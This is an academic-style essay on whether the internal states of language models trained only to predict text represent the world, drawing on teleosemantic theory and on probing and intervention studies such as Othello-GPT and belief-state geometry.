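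The other objection is that people used GPT-3 for tasks outside language, which might give it functions outside language. Butlin replies that an artefact's proper function is the intended performance that guided its making or modification. Using it for something else afterwards, without changing its form, gives it only an "expedient function". A chair doesn't acquire the proper function of holding doors open because somebody uses it for that. In Butlin's view, content depends on proper functions because content is supposed to explain how a process of selection shaped what a system does. His reply seems right about uses that people found for GPT-3 after its training. But its makers may not have intended it only to produce likely text, since OpenAI tested it on question answering and translation and presumably hoped that it would do well.

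Butlin admits that inferring the contents of a system's parts from its task is uncertain. We can infer what the system needs, but it may do its job in more than one way, as the case of GPT-3 shows. Someone whose only job was to guess tomorrow's sports headlines would benefit from watching the match. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly reply that prediction may, in certain domains, select for states that track whatever structure generates the text. Butlin grants that we can imagine a next-word predictor that works in a much more human-like way, but doesn't think GPT-3 was one.

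According to Grindrod, Butlin has since modified this position and presented the new one publicly, but Grindrod doesn't describe the change. *AI assertion*, a later paper by Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, still denies that models with pretraining and no fine-tuning can assert anything. It argues that a speaker making an assertion must produce outputs with the function of describing how things are, and must be open to sanction by those it deals with. These models fail the first requirement. But that requirement concerns only outputs, so states inside a base model could still have the function of tracking the world, just as a seismograph's needle may have the function of tracking earthquakes even if nobody ever connects it to an alarm.

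### A language about nothing

Grindrod agrees with Butlin's original conclusion and supports it with a thought experiment about a highly sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. A model trained on a large body of text in this language would plausibly become very good at predicting the next token, and could write new passages that followed the same patterns. But there would be nothing outside the text for its states to be about. Training on English sets the same kind of task, so Grindrod thinks it doesn't plausibly give a model's states world-involving functions either.

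The thought experiment shows that a model can predict tokens well without its internal states having the function of tracking the world. A model trained on English may still have states with that function, because two items that perform equally well can have different functions if selection kept them for different reasons.

Suppose a laboratory breeds bacteria in a tank with the same harmless amount of oxygen everywhere, and keeps only those that swim along a magnetic field. Their descendants might have internal magnets exactly like those of the ocean bacteria and follow a field just as well. The magnets of the tank bacteria would have the function of helping them follow the field, but no function to do with oxygen. That wouldn't be a reason to think that the magnets of ocean bacteria have no function to do with oxygen.

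A sceptic can make the thought experiment harder to answer by removing every difference that could affect training. Suppose a random device with no connection to Australia or anything else happened to produce exactly the same text that a real model learned from. If developers train two models on the two copies, starting from the same initial weights and taking the examples in the same order, every prediction, loss and update will be the same, so the models will end up with identical weights. The world contributed to the model trained on the original text only through how that text came to exist.

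Most teleosemanticists already accept that physically identical things can have different functions because of their histories, so they can hardly object to two identical language models with different functions. In a famous example by the philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create a perfect physical copy of a living man. Most teleosemanticists agree that this "Swampman" would at first have no functions and no thoughts, because nothing had been selected, even though his brain would match the man's exactly.

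But the sceptic can accept that the models have different pasts. The two sides disagree about whether that difference helps explain why training kept a state. In both cases, training kept the state because it helped to predict the text. In the ordinary case, the text was predictable partly because writers knew which city was the capital. A sceptic thinks the writers' knowledge explains the text but not the selection. Similarly, the geology of the ocean floor explains where the sediment lies, but the bacterium's magnets are not for tracking geology. An opponent thinks the writers' knowledge is part of one longer explanation, in which the state helped because it matched the capital.

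Cojocariu argues that teleosemantics loses its explanatory force when we apply it to systems selected for adequate language. The theory became credible as an account of creatures that have no language and were selected for feeding and fleeing successfully. A language model inherits its causal relation to things in the world from the people who wrote the text, so it lacks the close coupling that the theory was designed to explain.

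People rely on other people's words too, but they can starve or get hurt if those words are false, and a base model can't. This gives the sceptic a good reason to distrust easy comparisons with animals and with human testimony. Whether it is also a good reason to deny functions altogether depends on how much of the theory's appeal comes from needs like hunger rather than from selection itself. Garson's and Shea's accounts are based mainly on selection and feedback, so this objection damages them less than it would a theory based on survival.

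According to Grindrod, Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves acknowledge the sceptical view of base models, though they already allowed for exceptions in 2023, in domains such as simple games.

### What the states would represent instead

Functions about text can be sophisticated. Grindrod rejects the popular argument that models trained on raw text can learn only which words occur near each other. Statistical analysis often uncovers latent variables, which are unobserved conditions that help explain the data, and here those variables may be features of the language. In early systems, the vector from "man" to "woman" had roughly the same length and direction as the vector from "king" to "queen", although nobody had labelled any word as masculine or feminine. Later, researchers used probes to recover parts of speech, the roles of nouns in a sentence and which expressions refer to the same thing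 from the activations of the language model BERT. Someone who thinks text prediction gives only functions about text can accept all of this, because grammar and relations between words are still facts about language.

The clearest example of a state that tracks patterns of words comes from Word2vec, a method that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. It trains a small network to predict missing words and then uses some of the network's weights as a list of numbers for each word, known as an embedding. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that one version of the method in effect compresses a table of how strongly each word goes with each context. Their measure of strength, pointwise mutual information, compares how often a word w and a context c occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

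PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))]

If "Sydney" and "harbour" each appear in one passage in a thousand, they would appear together by chance in one passage in a million. If they actually appear together in one passage in 20,000, that is 50 times the chance rate, and the measure is log 50, or about 3.9. We can state the textual fact that numbers from a method like this reflect without mentioning boats or water.

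In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies Millikan's theory to one such algorithm in detail. Mallory concludes that embeddings are what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe a situation and direct a response to it. A bee's dance, for example, describes where nectar is and directs other bees to it. The descriptive part of an embedding's content is a set of facts about the contexts in which its word appears, so the theory gives embeddings content about text, even though it gives the bee's dance content about nectar.

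That result gives the sceptic substantial support, but it concerns the case where the sceptic's view is easiest to defend. An embedding stays the same wherever its word occurs, and a small network like Word2vec's does little processing between the words it receives and the words it predicts. A large language model computes new activations for every passage, through many layers, with later layers using what earlier ones produce. Mallory's conclusion may therefore be true of a large model's stored embeddings but not of states in its deeper layers.

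*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reaches the wider conclusion. It argues that language models have serious difficulty meeting teleosemantics' requirement that a representation have a suitable history of selection. It concludes that activation vectors and features (roughly, meaningful directions in a model's activations) in pretrained models represent "co-occurrence statistics", while fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. This conclusion is about which content the states have, whereas a philosopher who thought that training involved no selection at all would have to deny that they have any content.

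Most sentences longer than a few words have never been written before, so a model can't get far by storing how often each word followed each sequence of words. It has to generalise. On a generous reading, then, co-occurrence statistics must include the probabilities of words after passages that nobody has written yet. Those probabilities aren't a plain record of the training text, and some estimates of them are better than others. For a new passage about a journey through Australia, the quality of an estimate will depend partly on how people write and, very often, partly on where the cities are. If sceptics count everything that makes such an estimate good as a fact about co-occurrence, their claim becomes hard to refute but less informative.

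Ruyant reaches a related view in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* by applying several accounts from the philosophy of science to language models. These accounts explain how a scientific model, such as a map or a set of equations, represents its target. Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate pieces of language, which the developers define, and not the world directly. People mostly use the model to generate fictitious members of that class. This conclusion fits the claim that the model's task is about text, but it concerns the whole model as a tool that people use, so it doesn't establish what functions training gave to the model's internal states.

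Sceptics about these functions disagree about whether a model needs them to understand or to use words meaningfully. In 2021 Butlin inferred that language models could not understand human language, since understanding "my skin is red" requires a concept of skin. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can have understanding relevant to the world without states directed at the world. Grindrod thinks the words a model produces are meaningful even though its internal states don't meet the teleosemantic conditions for mental content. The words belong to a language that people already use to talk about things, so a model can use the name "Canberra" meaningfully without an internal state whose function is to track the city.

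## How could predicting text select for states that track the world?

In the 2025 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière make what they call the argument from pre-training. Their premise is that there are far more ways to express states of the world than there are states to express. Memorising all those expressions takes a lot of capacity, so a model predicts better for its size if it breaks text down into latent variables (the hidden conditions behind the words) and the ways of expressing them. Training therefore favours internal states that track the latent variables. If a latent variable is a condition in the world, such as the position of the pieces in a game, the states that track it have a world-involving function.

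### From many wordings to a few conditions

A small example shows how much less a model can need to store if it tracks the world. Suppose a passage describes the weather in five phrases. On a rainy day the writer picks each phrase from a list of ten, and on a dry day from a different list of ten. That makes 100,000 possible descriptions of each kind of weather. A model that stored what tends to follow each description would need 200,000 entries, and if its training text contained only 10,000 of the descriptions, it would have no basis for predicting what follows the other 190,000. A model that sorted the 20 phrases into rainy and dry ones would need 20 entries, plus a record of what tends to follow in each kind of weather. It could also handle descriptions that weren't in its training text.

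*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), by Millière and Cameron Buckner, makes the same point with numbers. Someone who has to continue the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 does better to store it as the prime numbers than to memorize each number, because the rule takes up less room and also gives the next number.

A compact solution can shape a model only if gradient descent finds it. *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* (2026) examines this in a simple model that predicts each token from the one before. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, a full table of which token follows which has 100 million entries. If each token instead has one list of 100 numbers for its role as input and another for its role as output, the model needs only 2 million numbers. Training from random starting values finds short lists that predict well. But these lists compress a table about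 tokens, and the result would hold even if none of the numbers matched a condition outside the text.

The step from "economical" to "tracks the latent variable" is therefore the doubtful one. *Does Learning the Right Latent Variables Necessarily Improve In-Context Learning?* starts from the fact that, for many tasks, an ideal predictor would infer the latent variable behind the examples it is given. Real models might do this, or they might rely on shortcuts. A model could learn one cue for "umbrella", another for "puddle" and a third for "the match was cancelled", without any single state that corresponds to rain. According to *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), models that predict the next step almost perfectly often fail to encode the overall layout of the street network their training data came from.

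Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training produces world-tracking states in domains where tracking the world is the most efficient way to predict well. They don't claim that it does so in every domain.

### What a state that recovers the weather is worth

Suppose that rain and dry weather are equally likely. In rain the next word is "umbrella" 90% of the time and "sunglasses" 10% of the time, and in dry weather it is the other way round. A model that ignores the weather can do no better than to give each word a probability of 50%, which costs it log 2, or 0.693 nats, on average. Now suppose that the earlier words reveal the weather, and that the model has a state that recovers it from them. It can then give the likelier word 90%, and its average loss is:

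−0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.325

The state reduces the loss by 0.368 nats per prediction, which is the mutual information between the weather and the next word, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Gradient descent will strengthen a pattern that reduces the loss in this way, so the example supports the claim that training can favour a state that correlates with the weather.

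*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) applies a similar measure to real models. It divides a word's probability after a matching token that stands for something in the environment by its probability after a mismatched one, then takes the logarithm. For "umbrella" in the weather example, that would be log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. But the "environment" in that study also consists of tokens, so the measure shows how much one part of a text helps to predict another.

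A low loss doesn't guarantee that a model's internal states are reliable, either. Some changes in the input to a model's last layer have no effect on its output. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that an internal state can therefore vary in these ways while every prediction remains ideal. To know whether a model has a reliable state for the weather, we have to look at its states as well as its loss.

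### What the results about compression prove

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. An encoder can store each word in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that word, and a decoder with the same model can reconstruct the text exactly. A million words like "umbrella" and "sunglasses" take up about a million bits if the model ignores the weather, but about 469,000 if it recovers the weather. Coelho Mollo and Millière draw support from work by Grégoire Delétang and colleagues on language models as compressors of this kind.

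The link between prediction and compression is mathematical and holds for any predictor. Ordinary file-compression programs shorten text by finding repeated strings, without tracking what the text describes. A language model's good compression therefore adds no evidence of world-tracking states beyond its good prediction. The link does help explain why memorising text saves no space overall. If we count the size of the model as well as the compressed file, a model that stores its training text has only moved the text from the file into the model. But the training loss doesn't count the size of the model. Developers choose the number of weights in advance, and a large enough model can memorise a good deal of text without any penalty in the loss.

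Coelho Mollo and Millière also appeal to the information bottleneck, a theory about compression that throws information away. Princeton's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* explains the difference with familiar examples: a zip file preserves everything, whereas a JPEG discards some details of a picture for good. Call the context X, the text that follows it Y and the model's internal state Z. The best state, on this theory, is the one that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

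I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z)

Here I stands for mutual information, and β is a positive number that weights information about the coming text. The formula penalises a state for the information it preserves about the context and rewards it for the information it carries about the coming text. If the 200,000 weather descriptions from earlier are equally likely, a state that preserves the exact description carries log 200,000, or 12.2 nats, about the context, while a state that preserves only the weather carries 0.693 nats. Both carry the same 0.368 nats about the next word, so the state that preserves only the weather scores better for any value of β.

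Real pretraining seems to go in this direction. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) followed the training of OLMo2 7B, an open model with seven billion weights. Its states first gained information about the text to come, then slowly lost information about the input and approached the theoretical limit. Other open models also ended up near the limit, though models with fewer than seven billion weights compressed little later in training. Earlier work on simpler networks had cast doubt on the theory, because compression sometimes depended on the mathematical function inside the artificial neurons, and some networks generalised well without compressing.

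The finding is good evidence that pretraining discards information that doesn't help with prediction, but it isn't evidence about what the remaining information is about, because Conklin and colleagues measured information about input and output tokens. They mostly used single tokens as labels, and never sequences of more than four. In the weather example, a state that preserves only the weather can equally well be described as preserving only whether "umbrella" tends to follow the description. The bottleneck formula gives no reason to prefer either account.

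The architecture also does not force a model to compress in the way the argument suggests. Most language models are transformers, which can use all the earlier tokens in their context. *Toy transformers may represent belief state geometry* describes an experiment in which narrowing a small transformer's internal states did not make it drop information that no longer helped it predict, probably because it could recompute that information from the context.

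The same body of theory has also led to the opposite conclusion. According to *Taming AI Bots* (2023), successful pretraining produces a representation that contains everything relevant to the next token and as little as possible about anything else. Such a representation would group sentences only by what is likely to come next, so the paper concludes that there is no meaning in a pretrained model. That conclusion is premature because, in a transformer, the states at one position also feed into the predictions at later positions, and training adjusts them for their effects on all of these. The weather, for example, can affect how likely the text is to mention an umbrella now, a puddle two sentences later and a cancelled match at the end of the page. A state that helps with all these predictions has to preserve something they have in common, and the most obvious candidate is the weather.

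### Tracking the weather or summarising the context?

Someone who thinks that prediction gives states only text-directed functions can offer a rival to that candidate. On this view, the words share a pattern of occurrence, and the state summarises the context in a way that suits this pattern. The two descriptions are hard to separate even mathematically. For example, if r is the probability of rain given the context, and the best probability for "umbrella" is 0.1 + 0.8r, then each number fixes the other, so a state that carries one also carries the other.

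A common reply is that a state might track the weather as a means of predicting words, much as hearts pump to circulate blood. The comparison needs some care because pumping is something a heart does, and it comes between the heart's contraction and the flow of blood. The weather is among the causes of the text, so it comes before the state rather than between the state and the prediction.

The honeybee's dance is a closer parallel, because past dances succeeded only by matching the location of the nectar. To see whether past predictions likewise succeeded by matching the weather, suppose now that the clues in the context point to the actual weather only 80% of the time. When they point to rain, the best probability for "umbrella" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, and the average loss is 0.573. The average loss is 0.41 when the clues are right about the weather and 1.24 when they are wrong.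 The state was useful overall because it usually matched the weather, and it did badly on average when it didn't.

This seems to me the best reason for thinking that the saving selects for tracking the weather.

A sceptic would say that 74% was the right probability in all these cases, given the context, so the state did its job perfectly even on days when the clues were misleading. On this view, the higher loss on those days was bad luck, as when a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and the day turns out dry.

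The sceptic can also put the point about holding the text fixed in terms of probability: the text screens off the world. One thing screens off another from a result if, once we know the first, the second makes no further difference to how probable the result is. In this case:

P(update | text, weather) = P(update | text)

Once we know every word of the training text, learning what the weather was tells us nothing more about how the weights will change.

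This objection to world-involving functions risks proving too much, because in every kind of learning, the causal chain from the world to the learner has a last link. When an animal learns to push a door to get food, the food changes its brain through taste and other internal signals. Given those signals, whether there was really food makes no further difference to what the animal learns. If screening off were enough to remove the food from the explanation, the states of Dretske's animal would have functions concerning only its own reward signals.

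The image on a frog's retina causes it to snap, but whether it gets a meal also depends on the fly by a route that doesn't go through the image. The model is similar if we separate its input, the context, from its target, the next word. The context doesn't screen off the weather from the next word, because after the same misleading description, "umbrella" is nine times as likely when it is raining as when it isn't. Only the context and the target together screen off the weather.

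The sceptic's best answer is that an animal's reward signals exist because evolution tied them to food, and nothing similar tied the next token to the weather. But the history of language did tie them together. Millikan holds that words survive in a language because of what they do for speakers and hearers, and people would stop using "rain" as they do if it never helped anyone learn about rain. The target of training therefore has a history that involves the world, but that history belongs to the language, and it is not obvious that it can give a model's states the function of tracking the world. So neither screening off nor this reply settles the question.

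### The writer as the hidden variable

Besides the weather and the text, a model's internal states might track the author's mind. Millière and Buckner suggest that the most efficient way to compress a document may be to encode the variables that produced it, and they name the author's beliefs, communicative intentions and knowledge of grammar. People write "umbrella" because they think it is raining, whether or not it is.

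Suppose that writers are right about the weather 95% of the time and choose their words according to what they believe. A state that recovers the writer's belief still lowers the loss to 0.325. A state that recovers the actual weather assigns the likelier word a probability of 86% and lowers the loss only to 0.405. If the context reveals both, training will favour the state that tracks the belief. A passage also tends to reveal its writer's beliefs more directly than the facts.

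Thousands of writers mention the capital of Poland, and nearly all of them have the same belief about it because they are writing about the same city. A model needs much less capacity to store that fact once, with some allowance for careless writers, than to store each writer's belief. The argument from pre-training is therefore stronger for states that track widely discussed facts, such as those about cities and dates, than for states that track the weather on a particular afternoon. A state that tracked a writer's beliefs would still have the function of tracking something in the world, since those beliefs are outside the text, but it would be about the writer.

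Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that the contents of a model's states may not line up with human concepts at all. A state that training selected because it helps predict "umbrella" might group rain with hail and with sunshine strong enough for parasols. Its function could depend on these conditions in the world even though no ordinary word covers the whole group.

### "Trained only to predict"

Goldstein and Levinstein claim more generally in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in lowering the loss, just as a biological trait gets its function from what natural selection favoured it for. They accept that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves weights toward lower loss. But they think this difference doesn't matter because both processes set a clear goal and make it possible to pursue that goal normally or abnormally.

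This claim is much broader than Coelho Mollo and Millière's because it covers every domain and every part of a model that helps with prediction. It is also less specific about content. A model can lower its loss by recording that "harbour" often follows "Sydney", and perhaps also by keeping track of where Sydney is. Both would count as functions, though only the second involves the world.

Goldstein and Levinstein therefore need a separate answer to the objection that a language model is trained only to predict the next word. They give four answers, the most important of which is that representing the world could be an efficient way to predict text. For example, some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. This idea underlies the argument from pre-training, and it faces the same question of whether training selected for tracking the world or for summarising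 the text.

They also reply that the objection overgeneralises, since human thought involves a lot of pattern recognition too. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that learning patterns rules out representing the world, but it is less convincing to a teleosemanticist, who can say that natural selection shaped human pattern recognition for finding food and avoiding danger.

They also answer by pointing to abilities that nobody explicitly trained for, such as solving a new kind of problem when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. On a selected-effects theory, this may even count against their position. If an ability doesn't help explain why training kept a state, exercising that ability is not the state's function, even if it is useful. Their remaining answer is based on what researchers have found inside models, including Othello-GPT, a small network trained on moves from the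 board game Othello.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious even about models that receive pictures. They doubt that learning to match images with their captions gave the states of CLIP, a 2021 model, world-involving functions, because they see no obvious pressure to track features of the world beyond what the matching required. But a base model is also under no obvious pressure to track anything beyond what prediction requires. If tracking a game board can be a means to predicting moves, recognising a dog in a photograph can surely be a means to finding the caption that mentions a dog. Perhaps matching allows more shortcuts, since CLIP only had to pick the right caption out of a limited batch. The difference between the two models would then be a matter of degree, which would have to be settled empirically.

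### Brains that predict their input

The worry about overgeneralising is stronger if brains work in a similar way. According to an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts the signals from its senses and learns from its errors. The world would then affect what the brain learns only through those signals, just as it affects what a language model learns only through text. Yet few people conclude that our perceptions are only about patterns in our nerves.

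An early version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper contains a thought experiment in which engineers fit millions of people at birth with a sensorigraph, an implant that records everything they perceive and every movement they make. The engineers then train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would learn how sights, sounds and movements go together, which a model trained on text cannot do directly. But its task would be the same kind as a language model's, and it would have no more direct access to the causes of its data. If someone thinks the richer recordings would give this network states about the world, the narrowness of text can't be the whole reason for denying such states to a language model.

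A teleosemanticist can still treat the brain differently. Natural selection presumably favoured brains that predict because the resulting states guided animals to food and away from predators. If so, the brain's immediate task is to predict sensory input, and that task serves the further purpose of dealing with the world. The sensorigraph network lacks this further purpose, and so does a base model, unless its developers' aims supply one. The further purpose explains how a brain that learns by prediction could have states about the world, but it doesn't show that prediction alone is sufficient. The comparison with the brain therefore weakens the objection to prediction as such, but does little against the objection to prediction that serves no further purpose.

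### Functions acquired during use

A model can adapt outside training through in-context learning, where it picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that this may also create functions, because the examples can set a new standard of success that depends on the world.

Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the suggestion with a study of colour terms by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, examples pairing colour names with RGB codes, which specify a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light. Goldstein and Levinstein report that GPT-3 could work out the right pairings for shades of blue even when all the examples were reds. Patel and Pavlick also used rotated versions of the colour space to check that GPT-3 was not just repeating memorised pairings. Whether a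 pairing is correct depends on what the colour looks like, so a state that helps GPT-3 find the correct pairing might, for the length of the prompt, have the function of tracking a colour.

This is probably not selection. In a typical prompt of this kind, all the examples come before the model gives any answer. The model forms a new state in response to the examples, but what that state did on earlier occasions has no effect on whether it is kept. The same kind of adaptation occurs in the weather example, where one clue that is right 80% of the time raises the probability of rain from 50% to 80%, and a second, independent clue raises it to 94%. The model's state changes with the evidence much as a barometer's needle moves when the pressure falls, which nobody would call selection.

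Work by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues, which Goldstein and Levinstein cite, supports this comparison. They found that in-context learning shares many features with Bayesian inference, in which the examples make some hypotheses about the task more probable and others less so. Goldstein and Levinstein argue from this that a model can change its beliefs while its weights are frozen. They may well be right, but changing beliefs in response to evidence is not the same as acquiring a new function. A long conversation in which a user corrects the model's answers comes closer to learning by trial and error. If some of the model's states persisted because they had led to answers the user accepted, that might count as selection on a small scale under a theory like Garson's or Shea's.

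Derived functions better explain what happens in the colour task. Pretraining may have given the weights the general function of producing states that fit whatever pattern the context contains. A state that GPT-3 forms in response to a few shades of red would then derive its function from those weights, as a new dance derives its function from the bee's dancing mechanism. A model's states can therefore have functions that no earlier state had. But a derived function can involve the world only as much as the function it comes from does. If pretraining gave the weights only the function of continuing patterns in text, the new state has the function of continuing a pattern of colour names and numbers, and the prompt can't give it the function of tracking colours.

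## What do experiments on models trained only to predict show?

Suppose a state in a trained network correlates with rain, or with a disc on a game board. The state might carry information about that condition, the network might use the information, and training might have kept the state because it carried the information. Each claim needs its own evidence. A probe can show that the state carries the information. To show that the network uses it, researchers perform an intervention, in which they change the state and check whether the output changes to match. Neither method shows why training kept the state, which is what determines the state's function on a selected-effects theory. Most of the experiments in this debate are probes and interventions, so they provide only indirect evidence about function.

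### Tests for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned conditions that many philosophers place on representation into tests that researchers can run on a language model. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if three conditions hold:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
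- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

To test for information, Harding trains a probe on some inputs and tries it on others. If Z is the property and h the activations, their mutual information is:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property before we know the activations, and H(Z | h) is our uncertainty after. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so the activations carry at least H(Z) minus that loss in information about the property. If half of all sentences have a singular subject, H(Z) is 0.693 nats, and a probe with an average loss of 0.1 shows that the activations carry at least 0.593 nats about the subject's number. A high loss is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because another kind of probe might succeed.

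To test whether a system uses a piece of information, researchers remove that information, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the system does worse. This is hard to do cleanly because the same activations carry information about many properties, and nobody knows in advance how later layers extract any of it. Harding therefore requires the intervention to reduce how much of the targeted information every plausible probe could recover.

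In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a test for misrepresentation. Suppose a model wrongly predicts a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe decodes "plural" from the activations, and shifting them towards "singular" corrects the verb, then a mistaken internal state probably caused the error. But Millière and Buckner point out that the test relies on a standard of correctness, which a theory of content has to supply.

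Some philosophers would drop parts of Harding's list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that tying representation to a particular task makes explanations less general, and that criteria for representation don't need to include misrepresentation. For teleosemantics, the difficulty is instead how to choose the task, which Harding stipulates in order to set the grounding problem aside. Even if a state passed every test relative to the task of predicting words, we still wouldn't know whether its function concerned the words or the world.

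### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players, one playing black and the other white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the mover's own, and trapped discs change colour. A list of moves shows which squares the players have filled, but one has to work through the game to find out which discs are now black.

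In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square a player can move to, and its design included no information that the squares form a grid. One version was trained on about 112,000 championship games between people, and another on 20 million games that a program generated by choosing random legal moves. The probes had to classify each square as black, white or empty.

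| | Untrained network | Championship games | Generated games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable move is illegal | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Lowest error of a linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Lowest error of a nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Memorization can't explain the legal moves. Li and colleagues removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the generated training set, and the error rate rose only to 0.02%. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* raises another worry, that a powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves and compute the board from it. The result for the untrained network counts against this, because that network also preserves some information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe misclassified about a quarter of the squares.

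Li and colleagues then chose a square, adjusted the activations until the probe's output for it changed, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, against 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In 1,000 positions that legal play can't reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The predictions for these unreachable positions can't have come from memory of familiar ones.

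When Li and colleagues altered the model's representation of a disc at one layer, however, the next layer partly changed it back, presumably because it was still receiving information about the actual moves. So they had to repeat the change at every later layer.

The linear probes failed because of how researchers had labelled the squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes were right about up to 99.6% of squares, while linear probes for black and white reached only 75%. This would happen if the network recorded the mover's own discs as +1 and the opponent's as −1. A black disc would then count as +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so no fixed weighting of the activations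 could pick out black discs throughout a game.

Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's predictions by adding one of these directions to its activations. When they switched a disc's owner this way, the predictions averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. When they erased a disc, the average was 0.02, compared with 2.73.

The form of this code is evidence, though only circumstantial, that training selected it because it helps with prediction. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the mover, and a disc's colour matters only because it determines this. The network's states are organised around the distinction between the mover's discs and the opponent's, although people describing the board would naturally start with black and white. If the representation of the board were an accidental by-product of training, it would be surprising to find it in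 the form most useful for prediction.

The network doesn't always need the whole board right to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, it often computed the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal, so cruder cues may be enough. Yet altering the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in these endgames, with an average of only 0.112 errors, so the network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

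More recent work has strengthened the basic finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, ran the Othello task on seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Using an unsupervised method, they matched the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. The features were very similar across models, which suggests that the board representations come from the task rather than from a quirk of one architecture.

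### Chests, beakers and hidden machines

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, studied two models trained on ordinary English text rather than Othello notation. The models, BART and T5, had learned to restore damaged passages. The researchers gave them some further training at predicting two sets of texts. In one, people gave instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers. The other came from TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures. If a chest contains only a key and the next sentence is "You pick up the key", the chest is now empty, even though the text doesn't state this. The researchers froze the models' weights and trained probes to recover such facts.

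For T5, the probes got every fact about an object right in 96.9% of cases in the text adventures and 75.5% in the beaker texts. Much of that accuracy was possible without tracking any changes, since assuming that nothing had changed gave 74.1% and 62.7%. The probes recovered a whole situation correctly in 53.8% of the adventures and 14.3% of the beaker texts. The models' states therefore carried real but incomplete information about what was happening. Most of this information came from general pretraining, since T5 still scored 94.3% and 74.1% without the extra training on these texts. Li, Nye and Andreas also report that altering the states predictably changed the text that the models generated.

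In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used data from hidden Markov models, which are imaginary machines that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. The tokens don't always reveal which state produced them. An ideal observer gives each state a probability and updates it after every token. The observer multiplies each state's probability by the chance that the state would have emitted the token, moves the result to the state that comes next, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

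One simple machine emits 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. Suppose an observer doesn't know at first where the machine is in this cycle. If the observer sees 0 and then 1, the random digit must be next. If the observer sees 1 and then 0, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next digit has a 50% chance of being 0, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. A network that kept only the information it needed to predict the next token would not distinguish these cases.

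Shai and colleagues found that transformers keep information that isn't needed to predict the next token. One machine they studied had 36 distinct ideal beliefs, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the network's states closely matched distances between these beliefs, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). They matched differences in next-token probabilities much less well, with an R² of 0.31. The information about the beliefs was spread across several layers and not all available in the last one. This supports the idea that training preserves information about conditions that matter to later text, such as the weather in the umbrella example.

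Recovering the ideal belief from a model's activations doesn't show whether the internal state tracks the hidden condition or summarises the context, because someone who knows how the machine works can calculate that belief from the tokens so far. The recovery is also evidence that the activations contain this information, but not, by itself, that the model uses it.

### Places, dates and truth

Nobody can work out Warsaw's location from the letters of its name, so a model that carries this information must have got it from its training text. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark recovered places and dates from Llama 2 with probes that used only linear combinations of its activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* adds that the same directions in the activations worked for different kinds of places, such as cities and landmarks, and when the wording of the prompt changed. Gurnee and Tegmark also found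 single neurons whose activity reliably correlated with location or time.

This is better evidence about the actual world than any Othello result, but it is evidence only that the model's internal states carry information about the world, not that the model uses that information or that training selected the states because they carry it.

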